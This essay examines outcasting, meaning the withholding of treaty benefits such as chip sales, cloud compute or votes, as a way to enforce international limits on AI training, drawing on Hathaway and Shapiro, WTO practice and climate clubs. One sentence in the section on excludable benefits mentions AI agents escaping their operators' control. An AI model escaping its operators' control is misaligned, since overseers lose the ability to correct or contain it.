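# Outcasting and the Denial of Treaty Benefits as Enforcement for AI Agreements

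## What is outcasting, and what could an AI agreement withhold?

Outcasting means enforcing a rule by exclusion, without force. A state that breaks the rule loses trade, technology, services or membership rights it would otherwise have. Treaties on trade, the ozone layer and international post already rely partly on outcasting. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) raise the question of whether states could enforce limits on AI the same way.

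Suppose that a group of states agrees to cap the size of AI training runs, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in each run (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Inspectors establish that one member has exceeded the cap, and the other members stop selling that state AI chips, the specialised data-centre processors used to train and run large models. The violator keeps the chips it already has, but it can no longer easily add to them or replace the ones that fail, so its next generation of models takes longer and costs more to build. No such agreement is currently in force.

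The term comes from *Outcasting*, by the American legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), who define it as denying "the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". They were answering the old objection that international law is not really law because no police force enforces it. Their summary of the article for a law blog, Opinio Juris' *Outcasting*, uses the World Trade Organization (WTO) as its main example. When a WTO panel finds that a state has broken the trade rules, WTO officials authorise the injured state to withdraw trade benefits from the violator, in proportion to the harm. This is external outcasting because other states, rather than WTO officials, carry out the exclusion. The chip cut-off in the invented case is also external. If the AI treaty's own council suspended the violator's vote or ended its technical assistance, that would be internal outcasting.

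Unlike outcasting, force physically stops a violation, as when a missile strike on a data centre ends a training run. A chip embargo changes only the consequences of continuing, so a state that already owns enough chips can finish the run it has started. Shaming is weaker than either, because a public finding of breach may damage a government's reputation but doesn't cut off its chips. Hathaway and Shapiro explicitly say that outcasting is more than shaming or shunning.

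Outcasting is harder to distinguish from ordinary economic sanctions. A government can impose sanctions for almost any reason, including rivalry, even on a state that has broken no rule. Outcasting is exclusion in response to a breach of a rule. In their blog summary, Hathaway and Shapiro go further and argue that international law can take away only the benefits it has generated. Read strictly, a chip cut-off fits this definition poorly, because states were buying chips long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. The drafters of an agreement could address this by having members promise one another access to chips, which a member would forfeit by breaching the agreement. But it is not clear that the strict reading is right. The same summary lists Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter among the regimes that use outcasting, and the economic measures available to the Security Council under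 that chapter reach well beyond benefits the Charter created.

The United States now restricts China's access to chips through export controls, which are national rules that require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes the policy as a way to keep the US technological lead. These controls are not outcasting, because they do not respond to a breach of any AI agreement. They show that a government can withhold chips from another state, but not that it would restore supply in return for compliance. Outcasting depends on that too, since a state that expects to lose the chips whatever it does has no reason to obey.

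### Public and excludable benefits

The main benefit of an AI agreement would be lower risk, which the complying states could not withhold from anyone. If a training cap prevents the release of a model that would help its users make a pathogen, people in a state that ignored the cap are as safe from that model as people in the states that observed it. The violator gets this protection as well as any advantage from its own larger model.

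The other members also can't sensibly respond in kind. In trade, a country can answer a tariff with a tariff, but answering an oversized training run with more of them would harm the members as well as the violator and abandon the treaty's purpose. For regimes that create public benefits, Hathaway and Shapiro point to cross-countermeasures, which withhold a different kind of benefit from the one the violator denied to others. Stopping chip sales in response to a dangerous training run would be a cross-countermeasure.

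Outcasting requires an excludable benefit, one that members can deny to a chosen state while still enjoying it themselves. Several benefits in AI might qualify, and they work quite differently.

- AI chips are physical goods from a small number of suppliers, which makes new deliveries fairly easy to stop. Chips already delivered stay in the violator's hands and go on working for years.
- Cloud compute is processing power that a customer rents remotely from whoever owns the chips. The owner can end the rental the same day, provided that it knows who the customer really is.
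- Access to a model that runs on its developer's own servers can end just as fast. An open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, is out of reach from the moment of publication, because anyone can keep a copy and run it.
- Technical help covers such things as training for engineers, advice to regulators and methods for testing models.
- Votes and seats in a treaty's institutions cost little to suspend. They are worth only as much as the decisions those institutions take.

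The law article *Treaty-Following AI* brings up two more benefits that an agreement could withhold. States that do not lead in AI might make access to their markets conditional on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) meeting agreed standards. The leading states might also promise a share of their future gains from AI to allies, unaligned states or even rivals. A promised share gives its recipients something to lose, which outcasting requires. But the recipients must believe that the leader will still pay once it is far ahead, and the article counts the continued enforcement of such promises among the hurdles facing any AI treaty.

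Excludability is a matter of degree. An excluded state can still get a withheld good through third countries or smugglers, or make a substitute at home, and this is called leakage. If half the world's traders ignore an embargo, the state loses access to much less than the embargo formally covers.

Members could fairly easily withhold safety help from a particular government, such as methods for testing a model before release or warnings that an AI agent has escaped its operators' control, but they probably should not. A state that has just broken a training limit has the models that most need testing, and an accident there may also harm other countries. Withholding safety help would therefore raise the risk that the agreement exists to lower. Withholding help that makes models more capable does not have this problem, though one team of engineers may well provide both kinds of help.

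### Non-parties and violators

An agreement could exclude non-parties, which are states that have not joined and are not bound by it, or non-compliant parties, which have joined but are breaking the rules. Arguments about excluding one group do not automatically apply to the other.

Excluding a non-party from a treaty's benefits gives it a reason to join. The members sell chips to one another but not to outsiders, and a government outside must decide whether the freedom to train models of any size is worth losing access to those chips. Since it never consented to the treaty, it has not breached it, and its exclusion is not, strictly speaking, punishment for disobedience. Hathaway and Shapiro nevertheless call states that stay out of treaties for fear of losing sovereignty "voluntary outcasts", since such states deny themselves the benefits of membership.

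Excluding a violator is a penalty, and it takes far more monitoring and collective decision-making than excluding a non-party. Anyone can see from the list of ratifications who has failed to join, but an oversized training run may take place in a closed building, and the members have to detect it, prove it and agree on a response before they stop any shipments. By then the violator may have spent years importing chips as a member in good standing. A non-party shut out from the start has no such stock unless it bought chips earlier or makes its own.

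The two uses also depend on each other. If members cut off violators but traded freely with non-parties, a violator facing the loss of its chip supply could withdraw from the treaty, wait out any notice period, and keep buying as an outsider. A treaty that punishes violators with a chip embargo must therefore also restrict sales to non-parties, or at least to states that have left. The fullest version is a closed trading club, whose members trade a regulated good only with one another. The drawback is that the treaty then puts pressure on states that never agreed to it, some of which may have no large AI developers and no wish to break its rules.

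### From chip design to model

Which states could carry out an exclusion depends on their place in the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips on the open market. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, and Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer. Nvidia has no chip factories, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates its most advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and from Micron in the United States. At these stages, a handful of governments have jurisdiction over companies that nobody can quickly replace, and an embargo without the United States, Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands would leave the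 excluded state with access to a major supplier.

Finished chips go into servers in data centres, where control passes to the building's owner and to the host state, which can inspect the building or cut its power. Many owners rent out the processing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services, all under American jurisdiction, while Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent run large Chinese ones. A chip's designer, owner and user may thus come from three different countries, and the chip itself may sit in a fourth. A US rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres in third countries, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

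The model comes last in the chain. Its developer controls the trained parameters, and therefore access to the model, as long as the parameters stay on servers the developer owns or rents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their leading models this way. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have published the parameters of many of their models, and American companies have published some too.

Along this path, the measures that take effect fastest give the least leverage. A cloud provider or model developer can shut out a customer within hours, but the customer may find another provider or download an open-weight model. A ban on chip sales takes months or years to have an effect, but substitutes are much harder to find. How hard they are to find is disputed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that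 China is placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own supply chain, and that it is probably many years behind. His government has an interest in this being true. The lack of orders could equally mean that Chinese buyers would accept worse chips to avoid depending on American ones, which would weaken a threat of exclusion because the threat relies on that dependence.

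### AI agreements at the end of 2026

The most important talks so far are between the United States and China. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired a first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026 (聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). On 25 September, after a summit in Washington between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, calling the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

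The United States and China had more contact in November but made few further commitments. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.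 His account, relayed in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is the main evidence for this understanding. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, and no account of its results appears to be public.

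None of this gives either state a rule it could enforce by outcasting, because the dialogue sets no limit on training or deployment. It offers incident warnings and perhaps testing methods, which a sensible government would keep sharing even with a violator. Chips are the benefit with real leverage, but they fall outside the arrangement, under American licensing rules that Washington changed three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

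The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the president and the heads of six technology companies had signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. No foreign government is a party, so the signatories have no membership from which to exclude a state.

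No treaty known to be in force combines limits on advanced AI with benefits, such as a right to chips or compute, that the other parties could suspend. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in 2024, but it neither caps training nor gives members such a right. Evidence on whether outcasting could work for AI therefore has to come from draft treaties, national export controls, and the record of older agreements on other goods.

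## How does exclusion enforce law without force?

Hathaway and Shapiro trace the objection that international law is not really law to John Austin, a nineteenth-century English legal philosopher who defined laws as a sovereign's commands, backed by threats. States have no common sovereign, so Austin concluded that international law was law "improperly so called".

H. L. A. Hart later showed, in *The Concept of Law*, that Austin's definition doesn't fit domestic law either. Courts apply custom though nobody commands it, and legislators pass statutes that bind themselves. Hathaway and Shapiro accept Hart's criticism but think a sceptic can restate the objection without a sovereign, by insisting that a legal system enforces its rules through its own officials and that those officials can use physical force. They call these conditions the "Modern State Conception" of law, because it models all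 law on a modern state's police, prosecutors and prisons. John Bolton, an American lawyer and diplomat, reasoned this way in 2000. He argued that someone who breaks a contract faces a court order and a procedure for enforcing it, and that treaties do not legally bind anyone because they have no such procedure.

Hathaway and Shapiro treat enforcement as a chain of rules. One rule requires a driver to pay the parking meter. If she doesn't, another requires her to pay a fine. If she ignores the fine, further rules apply to other people, such as the employer who must deduct the money from her wages or the officer who may seize her car. Under the Modern State Conception, at least one of these later rules must let officials use force against the violator or her property. Hathaway and Shapiro grant, for the sake of argument, that law needs such a chain, but they deny that it must include force by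 officials.

### Iceland and the medieval Church

Their first counterexample is Iceland between 930 and the 1260s. It had courts and a national assembly, the Allthing, but no army, police or public prosecutors. Victims brought their own cases. A defendant who lost a minor case owed three marks, and if he didn't pay he became a "lesser outlaw", banished for three years and stripped of his property. If he refused to leave, he became a full outlaw, exiled for life. Anyone who sheltered him risked outlawry too, a serious threat in a harsh country where people could hardly survive without their neighbours.

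Iceland is better evidence that law can be enforced without officials than that it can be enforced without force. Anyone could kill a full outlaw without being punished, and the man who had won the case against him had a duty to do so. Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that the Icelanders used violence as well as outcasting.

The Catholic Church came closer to enforcing law without force. From the twelfth century its courts formed an elaborate hierarchy, but canon law, the Church's own law, barred them from inflicting most physical punishments, so they relied on excommunication. Minor excommunication barred the offender from the sacraments. Under major excommunication, nobody was supposed to talk, eat or do business with him. The court had to warn him first, hear his defence, give its reasons in writing and allow an appeal. The penalty was meant to reform him, and the court had to lift it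 once he clearly had no intention of complying.

Even the Church could sometimes call on force. In England, a bishop could ask the royal government to imprison someone who had remained excommunicated for forty days, and the government routinely granted such requests. Louis IX of France refused them, so the Church there had to rely on exclusion. Overuse also weakened the penalty, because exclusion means little when most people are excluded. One French provincial assembly complained that most of the population was excommunicated.

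Hathaway and Shapiro's most useful modern example is President Nixon's surrender of the Watergate tapes, which the US Supreme Court ordered him to hand over in 1974. Nobody could easily have arrested Nixon, who commanded the armed forces, and the Court had no means of taking the tapes from him, but he complied. Perhaps he did so only because Congress would otherwise have removed him from office. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that, in that case, the threat of removal enforced the law, and removal is a form of exclusion.

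### Who carries out the exclusion

The World Health Organization uses internal outcasting against members that don't pay their contributions. Its governing body, the World Health Assembly, may suspend a debtor's vote and the services it receives, and may restore both later, but the debtor remains a member throughout.

The WTO's outcasting is external, so a violator faces a penalty only if the complaining government retaliates, and that government may decide that retaliation is not worth the trouble. Hathaway and Shapiro conclude that when a treaty that relies on external outcasting goes unenforced, the failure usually lies with its member states and not with the institution.

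Neither organisation uses force. Force can also be external, as when states fought in Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1991 with the Security Council's approval.

### Five design choices

According to Hathaway and Shapiro, external outcasting is the main way of enforcing international law, and its simplest form needs no institutions. A state that has suffered a breach may choose to withhold the same kind and amount of benefit from the violator, without asking anyone first. This can work for an agreement that lets each side's airlines fly over the other's territory. Each of the five design choices changes one feature of this simple form to address a particular problem.

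The first choice is whether exclusion is permissive or mandatory. A state that cuts off a trading partner also loses trade, so if exclusion is optional, many governments will leave it to others. The Security Council dealt with this in 1992 by ordering that "all States shall" impose aviation, diplomatic and arms sanctions on Libya, which was suspected in the bombing of two airliners. Mandatory sanctions require more agreement than voluntary ones, however. In 1963 the Council only called for an arms embargo on South Africa over apartheid, because Britain, France and others objected to punitive sanctions, and the embargo stayed voluntary for fourteen years.

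Governments are sometimes too eager to exclude. Manufacturers usually welcome a tariff on their foreign competitors, so a government may accuse a trading partner of a breach mainly to please them. Treaties can guard against this by requiring a ruling before anyone is excluded (adjudication) or by limiting the penalty to the harm done (proportionality). The WTO requires both. Without a ruling, each state judges its own case. In a 1978 dispute, France turned back an American flight, and the United States retaliated against French airlines before the two agreed to arbitrate. Adjudication requires a working tribunal. From December 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body had too few members to hear cases because the United States had blocked appointments, so a losing state could hold up retaliation by filing an appeal.

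Treaties also differ in whether the response is in kind. Members of the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, carry one another's mail, and under its 1947 convention a state that obstructed foreign mail crossing its territory could lose access to other countries' postal services. The European Convention on Human Rights could not work this way, because a government cannot sensibly respond to torture by torturing people itself. A state that persistently violates the convention instead risks expulsion from the Council of Europe, a cross-countermeasure that costs it a wide range of political and legal ties. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, but the war continued. Where a treaty has no suitable benefit to withhold, its drafters can create one, as the Montreal Protocol's drafters did by reserving trade in ozone-depleting chemicals for the parties.

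The last choice is whether only the injured state excludes the violator or third parties do so too. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that sanctions on Libya would have created minimal pressure if only Britain, Chad and Niger had imposed them. Third parties add pressure that one injured state often cannot apply alone. The WTO nevertheless allows only a state that has brought a complaint to retaliate.

Five choices with two options each give 32 possible combinations. Hathaway and Shapiro found real examples of eight.

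| Example | Exclusion is | Ruling first? | Benefit withheld | Matched to the harm? | Who excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures under customary law | Optional | No | Same kind | Yes | Injured state |
| WTO retaliation | Optional | Yes | Same kind | Yes | Injured state |
| Investor claims under the North American Free Trade Agreement | Optional | Yes | Different kind | Yes | Injured party |
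| Expulsion from the International Coffee Organization | Optional | Yes | Same kind | No | All members |
| Border checks under CITES, the endangered-species treaty | Mandatory | No | Different kind | Yes | All members |
| International Criminal Court | Mandatory | Yes | Different kind | Yes | All members |
| UN arms embargo on South Africa, 1963–1977 | Optional | Yes | Different kind | No | All members |
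| UN sanctions on Libya from 1992 | Mandatory | Yes | Different kind | No | All members |

Some of these cases stretch the idea of exclusion. In the investor cases, a state loses the benefit of immunity from being sued, and in the criminal cases it loses the sole right to prosecute its own citizens. A government that pays damages to a foreign investor keeps its trade and its place in the agreement, so it is hardly an outcast in the ordinary sense.

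The gaps among the other 24 combinations follow a pattern. Hathaway and Shapiro found no regime that *requires* the injured state alone to retaliate, presumably because a state that has been harmed seldom needs an obligation to do so. In-kind penalties are nearly always proportional, since a harsher response would do more damage to the cooperation it was supposed to protect. A proportional penalty of a different kind usually needs a ruling, because somebody has to decide how much lost trade corresponds to, say, a war crime. Third parties also rarely act without a ruling, since states that punish breaches that did not affect them can easily set off a round of retaliation.

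CITES is the exception on both of the last two points. A customs officer turns away an endangered animal or plant that lacks the right permit, and the refusal affects only that specimen. The standard is public and easy to apply, so a tribunal has little to decide. Hathaway and Shapiro say their survey is not exhaustive, so a combination missing from it may still exist. A combination's existence also doesn't show that it works.

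### A breached training limit

Hathaway and Shapiro don't discuss AI, but their scheme can be applied to a treaty that caps training runs. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and one member completes a run of 3 × 10²⁶. Releasing the other members from the cap might reduce the violator's lead, but it would defeat the treaty's purpose, so they need a cross-countermeasure such as halting chip sales to the violator.

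A proportional penalty is hard to define once the benefit is of a different kind. The excess here is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 1.3 × 10²² in a year, so the excess equals a year's work by roughly 16,000 chips. If the members withheld that many chips for a year, the penalty would match the excess computation but not the harm, which depends on what the model can do and who gets to use it. A model that helped people make a pathogen might do enormous damage even if other models of the same size did none.

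The other choices are easier. A breach harms no state more than the rest, so if only the injured state could respond, no state would be clearly entitled to act. Chip exporters would lose sales by excluding a violator, which is a reason to make exclusion mandatory. Some exporters would also be glad to slow a competitor down, so there is reason to require a ruling first. These choices lead to the combination in the last row of the table, where Hathaway and Shapiro also place the suspension of trading rights under the Montreal Protocol. This combination requires more of an agreement's members than any other in the table.

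A numerical cap on the size of training runs would probably need a tribunal, because the size of a run has to be reconstructed from records that the violator controls, and the members may well disagree about the result. CITES does without a tribunal because a customs officer can see that a permit is missing.

### Limits that Hathaway and Shapiro concede

Exclusion can take away only the benefits a state still receives. By 2011, Burma (Myanmar) was under so many sanctions that Hathaway and Shapiro saw few benefits left to withdraw. Exclusion hurts its target more when more states take part, so a small agreement may have little to threaten with. Outcasting can also harm the system it protects, because it often means suspending the rules that members want everyone to follow. Hathaway and Shapiro warn that too much outcasting could cause the whole arrangement to collapse.

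Powerful states have less to fear from exclusion. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against the United States over restrictions on online gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year under the WTO's intellectual property agreement. (The breach concerned services, so even WTO retaliation is not always in kind.) Antigua had not used this right when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. The sum was a small fraction of what it had asked for. Antigua also depended heavily on the United States, which supplied 58.2 percent of its imports in 2007 and bought 23.5 percent of its exports. *Outcasting as Inclusion and Exclusion* (2011), part of the Opinio Juris online symposium on Hathaway and Shapiro's article, notes that the countries which contribute most to a regime tend to be powerful in other ways, including militarily. A reader commenting on Hathaway and Shapiro's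 post asked whether the postal union should have expelled the United States for invading Iraq, or whether outcasting was only for countries like Kenya.

Outcasting also relies on detecting violations. Efforts to stop tankers discharging oil at sea have long suffered from the difficulty of tracing a slick to a particular ship. Every form of enforcement has this problem, but it might be severe for an AI agreement, since an oversized training run leaves nothing as visible as an oil slick.

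An outcast may simply ignore its exclusion, which they consider the most significant limit of outcasting. MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, requires port authorities to stop a seriously substandard tanker from sailing until its owner has corrected the faults. If the crew tries to leave anyway, only force can keep the ship in port. Exclusion works without force when the benefit depends entirely on what the excluding states do. A government can recall its diplomats or stop trading without the other side's cooperation. The same is true of refusing to sell new chips. An order to switch off chips that the violator already owns is more like the order to the tanker, because the violator may disobey it.

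### The critics

Whether exclusion counts as enforcement depends on how enforcement is defined. Kleinfeld (2011) defines it by its purpose, which he argues is to make legal norms a reality, since nobody values enforcement for its own sake. On this definition police have no special status, and a trade embargo can count as enforcement if it is meant to bring the target back into compliance, but not if it will stay in place whatever the target does. Besson, in *International Legality*, credits Hathaway and Shapiro with new insight into how enforcement relates to the legal status of a rule. A scholar of EU law was less sure that the question matters, and suggested in Opinio Juris' *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* (2011) that it might seem important only because academics are interested in their own disciplines. Hathaway and Shapiro think it matters morally, because whether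 people ought to obey international law depends partly on whether it is law.

In *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* (Opinio Juris), the international lawyer Peter Spiro objects that the theory is too centred on states. He doubts that it can account for codes of conduct and other standards that no treaty contains. Hathaway and Shapiro count some public shaming of human rights violators as outcasting, provided that its legal purpose is to induce compliance. Spiro replies that shaming by campaign groups has little in common with their other examples, nearly all of which are formal treaty mechanisms. He also points out that the International Criminal Court puts individuals in real prisons, the kind of enforcement that the Modern State Conception requires. In *Hathaway and Shapiro Respond Part II* (2011), Hathaway and Shapiro accept that they treat states as sovereign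 but reject the conclusions that others often draw from this, including the case for shielding American institutions from international law.

Spiro allows that the theory may still be useful for treaties, which is the use that matters for an AI agreement between governments. He also remarks in passing that even in treaty regimes, most sanctions are informal and formal expulsion is rare. This is more damaging to the theory because, if he is right, the written procedures that Hathaway and Shapiro classify may influence governments less than informal pressure does.

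*The role of outcasting in the world order* (2018), a response to Hathaway and Shapiro's book *The Internationalists*, objects that outcasting is not new, because it is the same as what lawyers once called reprisals or self-help and now call countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break a state's obligations but is lawful as a response to another state's breach. Hathaway and Shapiro's 2011 article had already listed countermeasures as one type of outcasting. But a state that stops selling goods it never promised to sell breaks no obligation, so it needs no special justification. Hathaway and Shapiro also say that countermeasures are optional and reserved for the injured state, whereas outcasting may be compulsory and open to third parties. They drew similar distinctions in 2011 when they answered an older theory by the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato.

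The charge of relabelling is therefore only partly right. The 2018 article also demands that such measures come under international control. This demand is harder to dismiss, and Hathaway and Shapiro largely share the concern behind it, since they regard adjudication as the main safeguard against abuse. The article also describes the US administration of the time as a threat to the world order and urges other states to keep developing sanctions without it. This would be difficult for AI chips, because American companies design most of them.

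The political scientist Gary Bass raised the most practical objection. In *Gary Bass Responds to Hathaway and Shapiro on Outcasting* (Bass, 2011), he agrees that international law is law, but in a later post he asked for evidence of when outcasting changes what states do, both from statistics and from tracing how governments reached their decisions. In *Hathaway and Shapiro Respond* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011), they answered that their classification was a first step. It was a small one, because the sceptic's requirement, as they interpret it, is only that law give states a reason to obey, and governments can ignore the reason a penalty gives them. They do claim that outcasting succeeded in Libya, which eventually surrendered the bombing suspects for trial. But they don't separate the effect of the sanctions from that of other pressures on Libya's government, and they cite no comparable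 case to support their view that voluntary sanctions would have achieved less.

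## When does the threat of exclusion change what a state does?

In the simplest answer to Bass's question, a government considering a breach compares what it would gain with what it can expect to lose. Let p be the chance that the other members detect the breach, q the chance that they then exclude the violator, and V the benefit the violator would lose each year while excluded. The government complies if its yearly gain from violating is less than p × q × V.

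Suppose that breaking a training cap is worth $10 billion a year to a member, that access to the other members' chips is worth $25 billion, and that inspectors have a 60 percent chance of detecting a breach. If the government puts q, the chance that exclusion follows detection, at 0.5, it expects to lose 0.6 × 0.5 × 25 = $7.5 billion, which is less than it gains by violating. If it puts q at 0.9, the expected loss is $13.5 billion, which is more than it gains. The threat deters this member only if it thinks q is above two-thirds. A greater willingness to exclude violators can only partly make up for poor inspection, though. If inspectors have less than a 40 percent chance of detecting a breach, this member does better by cheating even when exclusion is certain to follow detection.

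A penalty equal to the gain from a breach is too small to deter it, because violators sometimes escape the penalty. In this example, even when q is 0.9, only 54 percent of breaches lead to exclusion, so a violator's loss from exclusion must exceed 18.5 to outweigh a gain of 10.

The rule also assumes that a member keeps its chips if it complies. Suppose it sees a 20 percent chance of losing them anyway, through a false accusation or a change of government in the supplying country. Breaking the cap then raises its risk of exclusion from 20 to 54 percent. The extra 34 percentage points add an expected loss of only 8.5, so the member is again better off violating, even though the other members are as determined to punish as before.

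Timing matters too. The United States raised tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against it. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, to start in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, presents the case as an example of a treaty working, since the threat alone was enough to end the violation. But American steelmakers had already had well over a year of protection, and Barrett thinks the long delay before retaliation is probably why the violation was attractive.

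### Joining

Detection doesn't matter for a state outside the treaty, which only has to weigh the burdens of joining against the benefits open to members. Those benefits grow with membership, because each new member is one more state that deals only with other members. Suppose each existing member adds benefits worth 0.5 a year, and the burdens of joining come to 10 a year. The benefits would then exceed the burdens once there were more than 20 members. A state would stay out if there were 12 members, because the benefits would be only 6, but would join if there were 30, when they would be 15.

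Now suppose there are 41 states in all. If nobody has joined, the first state to join gives up 10 and gets nothing. If everybody has joined, a state that leaves saves 10 and loses 20. No state has a reason to change its choice alone in either situation, so both are stable. A tipping point lies between them. A club of 15 tends to lose members, since each member gets only 7 from the other 14, and a club of 25 tends to grow. The Montreal Protocol is the standard example of a treaty that tipped towards full membership.

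Drafters can help a treaty past this point by delaying its obligations until enough states have ratified. If the treaty takes effect only when the twenty-fifth state ratifies, no early signatory has to give up 10 while only a few others have joined. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had such a clause, but Barrett finds that it did little to change behaviour. States lost little by staying out of Kyoto, so a larger membership gave them no stronger reason to join.

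A closed trading club is harder to start, because a state that joins also gives up its trade in the regulated good with the remaining outsiders. If every partner is worth 0.5, a state facing 25 members gains 12.5 from trading with them but loses 7.5 from the other fifteen outsiders. The net gain of 5 is less than the cost of 10, and joining is worthwhile only once there are more than 30 members. In practice, partners differ in value, and a single large chip exporter could matter more to an outsider than thirty importers.

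### Nordhaus's climate club

The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated such costs and benefits for climate policy. He wanted to solve the problem of free-riding, which means enjoying a public benefit without contributing to it. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus calculates that in a world of ten equal countries, each acting alone would set its carbon price at 10 percent of the efficient level. With countries of their actual sizes, the figure is about 12 percent.

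Countries can do better by forming a coalition, but in the simplest version of the model only coalitions of two or three are stable. In a larger coalition, each member must cut its emissions more, and eventually one does better by leaving and benefiting from the others' cuts.

Members of William Nordhaus's proposed climate club keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from outsiders. He tested the idea on 15 regions, some of them single countries and some groups such as Latin America, with four target prices and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 percent. For 38 of the 44 combinations, he found a coalition that no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving.

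The figures for the United States show how the tariff works, assuming a carbon price of $25 a ton and a club that the other high-income countries have already joined.

| Choice for the United States | Climate effect | Trade effect | Total ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join, no tariff | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Stay out, no tariff | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Join, 4% tariff | −1.2 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Stay out, 4% tariff | 7.0 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

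Joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if members imposed no tariff on outsiders, but $44.1 billion better off if they did. Most of this change comes from the $36.7 billion the country would gain by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, and much less comes from the tariffs it would escape. Without that gain, joining would still leave it better off, but only by $7.4 billion. A chip embargo would bring its members no tariff revenue, and the exporters among them would lose sales, so the case for joining an AI club would be closer to the case without the gain from import taxes, or weaker.

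The trade gain also overcomes the club's tipping problem, because a state can gain by joining alone. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the only member of a club with a 2 percent tariff, so an outcome in which no state joins would not be stable.

No region joined without a tariff. With a target carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3 percent tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 percent tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff left some regions out. At mid-range tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff and a small club could do them little harm. Canada joined in 88 percent of the combinations with a tariff, but South Africa, whose economy emits a lot of carbon for its size, joined in only 45 percent.

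The model's most important assumption is that outsiders never retaliate. Nordhaus knows this is unrealistic under present rules and proposes amending trade law to forbid retaliation. A club of one that taxed the whole world's exports could easily lose its $23 billion if the world responded in kind. The model also covers a single period, so it can't show how a club would grow from year to year. Nordhaus himself points out this feature of early climate-club models in *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021).

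Other models of exclusion give less encouraging results. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) examined an embargo in a world of two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and in the damage they suffer. In some of their numerical cases, the embargo stabilised an agreement that would otherwise have failed, but in others it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

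### Carrying out the threat

The other members decide q, and most forms of exclusion reduce their own trade too. Nordhaus's tariffs avoid this problem because small tariffs tend to benefit the country that imposes them.

Barrett warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. In the earlier example, members might raise the violator's loss from 25 to 40 to strengthen the threat. If the harsher embargo also hurt members so much that q fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the violator's expected loss would drop from 13.5 to 9.6, and the state would gain by violating.

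Kyoto shows how members' interests can undermine a penalty. Countries could trade emission permits under the treaty, and a country that exceeded its limit could lose the right to trade. But suspending a country that sold many permits would raise the price for buyers, and suspending one that bought many would lower the price and hurt sellers. Some compliant members would lose either way, so Barrett doubts that members would have suspended a violator in important cases. Kyoto's other penalty required a violator to cut an extra 130 tons of emissions in the next period for every 100 tons of excess. But the violator's limit for that period needed its consent, so it could insist on one generous enough to cancel the penalty.

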